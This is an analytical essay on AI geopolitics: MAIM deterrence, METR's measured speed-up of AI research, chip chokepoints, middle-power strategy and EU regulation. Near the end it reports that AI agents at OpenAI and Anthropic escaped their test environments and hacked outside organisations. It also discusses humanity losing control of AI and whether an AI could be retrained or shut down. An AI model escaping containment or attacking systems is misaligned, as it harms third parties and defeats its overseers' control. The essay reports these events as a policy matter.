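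Satellite images can reveal roughly how much computing power a site has, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger demonstrated, but learning what the computers are achieving is much harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had privileged access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If people inside the company can't estimate the rate more precisely, a foreign intelligence agency probably can't either.

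Critics of MAIM's red lines object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague deterrent can hold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. They also point to fully autonomous AI research as a warning sign. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the METR assessment, most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from AI doing AI research. Progress towards full autonomy has so far been gradual, much as the critics predicted, and a rival would find it hard to tell when AI had gone from assisting research to automating it.

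The critics also think that sabotage would either fail or lead to escalation. Mazarr argues that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state would lose the same thing by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They add that if it ignored a series of warnings and limited attacks, its rivals would know what it intended. The two regard sabotage as proportionate self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect international norms to change once governments understand the stakes.

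Two of these replies are in tension. Hendrycks and Khoja use an American threat to show that vague deterrents work, and Wildeford and Delaney expect much the same threat to deter China from sabotage. If the Chinese government believed this threat, it might hesitate to launch a cyberattack on American data centres, which would weaken MAIM.

MAIM's critics at RAND and its defenders also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden them, so that nobody can gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening could look like a drastic escalation and want projects to stay visible and vulnerable. The disagreement depends on how large the first-mover advantage is. Protecting data centres would terrify rivals if superintelligence meant dominance, but it is a sensible precaution if progress is gradual.

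Delaney later estimated a chance of about 25% that MAIM would work as a description of what states will do. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: 70% that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence, 60% that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's judgements. Delaney treats them as largely independent, but the second depends partly on the third, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply predates the estimate, so it does not address it.

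### Would the lead compound?

The danger of a race depends a great deal on whether a lead of several months grows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

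Suppose that China stays 7.2 months behind, close to Epoch AI's average of seven, and that its models follow the same trend. Time horizons double twice in 7.2 months, so the leader's is four times as long as China's. If American models can do 27-hour tasks, Chinese models can do tasks of just under seven hours. After another 7.2 months, American models could do 108-hour tasks and Chinese models 27-hour tasks. The difference in hours would have grown, but the ratio would still be four and China would still be 7.2 months behind. The range of four to nine months for China's lag corresponds to a ratio of about two to six.

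However fast progress is, a lead therefore compounds only if the leader speeds up before its rival does. If the leader's doubling time fell to 1.8 months, and China reached the same point and the same pace 7.2 months later, the leader would go through four doublings in those 7.2 months and China two. The ratio would rise from 4 to 16 and then stop, much as the gap does in the tenfold example from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The ratio would keep growing only if every improvement in AI sped up research again.

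The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic makes a decisive advantage for the first state to reach AGI more plausible than it was a year ago. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chinese laboratories may also be getting some of the same speed-up from their own models.

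Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI does more and better research work; that work has to increase the total research effort; and the extra effort has to produce better AI. The second stage is the doubtful one, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and additional AI workers may just wait for chips. The doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of compute would limit progress immediately, but it could still do so later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, yet calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

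A compute bottleneck might not help China, because although it would slow the leader's acceleration, it would also make the race depend more on chips, where the United States is far ahead. China could try to close the gap by stealing a leading model, and Wildeford and Delaney think it very likely could under current security. Delaney points out that even with the same model, China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing.

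A state with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into a large lead in weapons before its rival caught up. A wonder weapon in cyberspace might make that possible quickly, but a shift that depended on factories and retrained armies could take longer than the AI lead lasted. Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. States can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and Delaney expects that even an unusually successful attack on a large arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Britain, France and India have smaller arsenals than China, so the same attack would leave them with fewer warheads.

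## The case that middle powers still matter

### Trading chips and support for access

Even if nearly everything the strategists predict is right, middle powers still have something to bargain with. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by Forethought, Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence and can imagine the United States ending up with 99% of world output. But he thinks China might get there first, so for now the United States needs its allies. He proposes that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe's democracies set conditions for their help.

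In return, middle powers would ask for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. To get it, governments could host data centres for AI companies, buy large stakes in them once they go public, and support American foreign policy. They could also use so much AI that cutting them off would cost the companies dearly. But a country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American AI would probably suffer more from a cut-off than the supplier would. Davidson doesn't advise middle powers to build their own frontier models, because he doubts they could catch up.

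Access to AI alone might keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If American AI companies kept a quarter of the gains from AI, and 60% of the rest arose abroad, other countries would receive 45% of the gains (0.75 × 0.6). If the companies kept three-quarters, that share would fall to 15%. China would take part of it in either case. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that middle powers should want American AI companies to keep undercutting one another on price, and should fear the merger that Aschenbrenner predicted.

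Davidson thinks allies can't bargain unless they could get advanced AI from someone else, and China is the only other supplier near the frontier. He says that if the United States refused them access, they should be willing to sell their chips and chip-making machines to China. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider. The strategists' obvious reply is that Washington wouldn't believe the threat. Taiwan would strengthen a state that claims its territory, Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, and China has too little compute to serve many new customers. One reader of the plan also worried that encouraging allies to play both sides would end in chaos. A threat to buy some Chinese AI would be more credible but would worry Washington less.

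The bargain might not survive the arrival of superintelligence, so Davidson suggests that allies might eventually demand "kill switches" on American data centres, which would let them destroy the machines if Washington broke its word. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that.

If the allies fell far behind anyway, they would use their remaining leverage to insist that the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to help it attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. America could still grow as rich as it liked. On the optimistic view, Americans would give up little by agreeing, because they have little desire to conquer countries like Britain or Japan.

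Davidson has serious doubts about this part of his own plan. The promise would bind the United States only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb the data centres it ran on. In effect, Americans would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, which he concedes might "seem insane" to them. Foreign inspectors would have to check how the company trained the model and also judge whether people and other AIs could ever overpower it, which he compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. For now, he wants allies to press for openness about the rules that government AI follows, and for military AI that obeys international law. Both requests are realistic, but a later administration could reverse either policy.

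### A coalition to stop the race

Other readers of the plan objected that middle powers should try to prevent superintelligence instead of selling parts for it. One group of researchers has worked out how middle powers might do this. The researchers assume that access to AI outweighs every other source of power, and that whoever first automates AI research pulls steadily further ahead. Under these assumptions, a race can end in three ways: one superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage, humanity loses control of the AI, or the losing superpower attacks while it still can and starts a devastating war.

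In this model, a middle power can't win the race or stop it alone. It may be tempted to side with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a ruinous war and then treat its ally decently when nothing compels it to. A government that gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had gone well, would put the wager's chance of success at about 41%. Davidson's plan is mostly meant to improve the odds of decent treatment.

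The model assumes that a lead in AI keeps growing, which many at RAND doubt. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, the researchers think the outcome is much harder to predict. They still expect middle powers to lose influence in that case if companies based in a superpower automate large parts of their economies.

They propose an agreement to prevent superintelligence that middle powers could begin without either superpower. The agreement could borrow verification methods from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how states that distrust each other could check compliance, settle disputes and withdraw. The draft treaty would also recognise a right to conduct narrow cyber or military operations, as a last resort, against facilities developing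 superintelligence.

The middle-power agreement mainly aims to get other states to accept such rules. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would escalate the penalties in steps fixed in advance, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at once, so that a superpower would have to spread its retaliation across the group. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.

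None of this would start until the members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the EU together have more than a quarter of the output but only about 9% of the population, so these rich allies wouldn't qualify on their own. The EU and India together would just clear both thresholds. India would therefore be close to indispensable, whereas in an American-led alliance it would probably be a junior partner.

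As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying out. Either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face economic isolation. But the United States would surely try to split the coalition before then. It could offer Japan or Poland frontier AI and military protection in exchange for leaving, much as Aschenbrenner's two-tier coalition rewards states that cooperate. A member that expected others to defect would do best to defect early, while the offer was still generous.

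MIRI argues that a treaty can work without every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. That is more reassuring for a coalition that includes the United States, where most cloud companies are, because middle powers alone would have the factories but not the cloud computing. The proposal concedes that it has to be adopted early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might tolerate even total isolation. Still, it addresses whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, a question on which Davidson's allies would have much less say.

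### Prospering without a frontier model

More hopeful strategists accept that middle powers have lost the race to build frontier AI, but think the race to use it matters more. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and perhaps lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working bureaucracies and industries to transform. This fits the history of the tank, which Britain invented and Germany used better. But the argument assumes that someone will keep supplying the AI, and the paper lists durable access among the questions that middle powers have yet to answer. Another is how to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital, and from their economies to the countries that build AI.

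Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is less hopeful about what happens by default. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that most countries without frontier models would get all of AI's risks and few of its benefits. He thinks a middle power's best strategy depends on what the superpowers believe they are racing for. A superpower that saw AI as a weapon, he writes in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, would share it only with states that were useful and could keep secrets. One that saw it as a commodity, like oil, would sell it to anyone with the money. If America tightly restricted access to its models while China sold its own cheaply, a country like India would have to choose between an expensive place at the frontier and cheaper technology some months behind. Washington has lately treated AI partly as a commodity and partly as a weapon, selling more chips abroad while restricting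 its most dangerous models.

Chatham House, a London think tank, describes four ways for a middle power to respond. It can specialise in one or two parts of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with its neighbours, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States, using its money and energy supplies to negotiate access to advanced American models. Japan hedges, relying on Nvidia and American cloud companies while paying for Japanese-language models for its own government. Chatham House now considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain, though at the time the sale seemed to show confidence in British AI. It wants governments to have the power to block such takeovers.

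*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) calls complete self-reliance an illusion and favours small groups of countries that need one another. Liu's example is the supply of optical parts for advanced AI chips. Soitec in France specialises in the base material, Tower Semiconductor in Israel in wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden in lasers. Liu hopes that such "balanced interdependence" will deter a superpower from bullying any of its partners. This interdependence may be uneven, however, since Sweden would find it much harder to replace American cloud computing than the United States would to replace a Swedish laser maker.

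RAND's European branch is gloomier about the continent's prospects. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, find that Europe has limited leverage and no coherent strategy. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* warns that Europe could be forced to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and marginalisation. It estimates that Europe has 5% of the world's AI compute and that its models lag by six to twelve months.

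Some of the middle powers' weakness is self-inflicted. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that the Biden administration's chip-export rule sorted countries into tiers, and even put EU members in different ones, yet hardly any senior politician in the affected countries objected. The Emirates, however, negotiated with Washington until the rule changed. Europe could also cheaply improve its knowledge of what is coming. According to RAND, the EU's AI Office had €46 million in funding, against £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although the EU has far more people to protect and companies to regulate.

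### Chokepoints in the chip supply

Middle powers hold several chokepoints, steps in the supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform. Each chokepoint has a drawback as a bargaining tool.

| What AI needs | Who supplies it | Why it is hard to use against Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker, with optics from Zeiss in Germany | The machines contain American technology |
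| The most advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan, with roughly 90% of production | Taiwan depends on American protection |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Mainly South Korea | South Korea is an American ally, and the US company Micron also makes this memory |

ASML has the strongest position. The laser in one of its machines has 457,329 parts, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon spent billions trying and failing to build a rival machine. But the laser business that ASML relies on is partly in the United States, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that use American technology. So far the chokepoint has mostly served American policy. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China, which slowed Chinese chip-making considerably. Leicht describes European controls on ASML's exports as a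 "desperation move" that would probably hurt Europe's own economy.

If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines tomorrow, the factories that already had them would go on making chips, and the chips already in data centres would go on working. An embargo might therefore take a year or more to reduce American compute noticeably, which would be too slow to affect an intelligence explosion that lasted months. Cutting off memory or finished processors would reduce it faster, as would refusing to service the machines.

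Using a chokepoint also encourages others to find a way around it. Liu recalls that Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea then developed its own suppliers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make its own chips, and TSMC already produces advanced ones in Arizona. Making chips in the United States reduces Taiwan's leverage much more than the Netherlands', because a factory in Arizona still needs ASML's machines. The strategists are right that leverage from chips will shrink, but some of it may well outlast the next few years, which they consider decisive.

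### Allies, access and secrets in 2026

The American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica suggests that Washington sees a need for partners. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, were not among the founders. Qatar and the Emirates, which have money and energy but make no advanced chips, joined in January 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The broad membership makes the group useful to Washington but also makes each member easier to do without.

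Access to Anthropic's Mythos model is a better test, because the allies wanted something that Washington might not give. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so in April Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and agencies that could use it to repair their systems. It soon planned to give British banks access too (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). At the start of June it was ready to add ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

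The next day, news came that Anthropic would extend Mythos access to more than 15 countries. The recipients reportedly included NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and the Korean groups Samsung and SK, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026). Samsung and SK both make the memory that AI chips need, so their inclusion is what one would expect under Davidson's bargain, though Anthropic may simply have wanted to protect companies on which much of the world's hardware depends.

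Anthropic then told ENISA that it could no longer have access, while a small group of other users kept theirs. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* links the decision to American export restrictions. By July the US government had changed course, and Anthropic was working with it to widen access to international partners again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile. Most foreign users still had some access to advanced AI, since Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards, to the public worldwide on 1 July.

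Even Britain, perhaps the best-connected middle power, could not count on its position. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the AI Security Institute test it first, although the company had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this had never happened with an Anthropic model. Close allies did better than others over the year, but a decision in Washington or San Francisco could undo their advantage within weeks.

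Allies also learned of a security problem second-hand. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. The Americans then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The companies did not say which algorithms were affected, but they said the public faced no immediate threat and newer American standards were safe. Other governments can therefore protect themselves by switching to those standards, but any that have not been briefed must decide how urgently to switch without knowing what the weaknesses are.

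### What Brussels can regulate

The EU's market of about 440 million people also gives it influence that doesn't depend on chips or American goodwill. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). During the summer, AI agents at both companies broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies.

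Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the escapes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

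That argument matters because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company's own research programme, possibly months before the company sold anything to Europeans. If the exemption protects such work, the EU can regulate the resulting products but has little say over how companies race to build them. If it doesn't, the EU could demand safeguards in San Francisco laboratories, at least while the companies still need European customers. A company that thought it was months from superintelligence might decide it no longer needed those customers.
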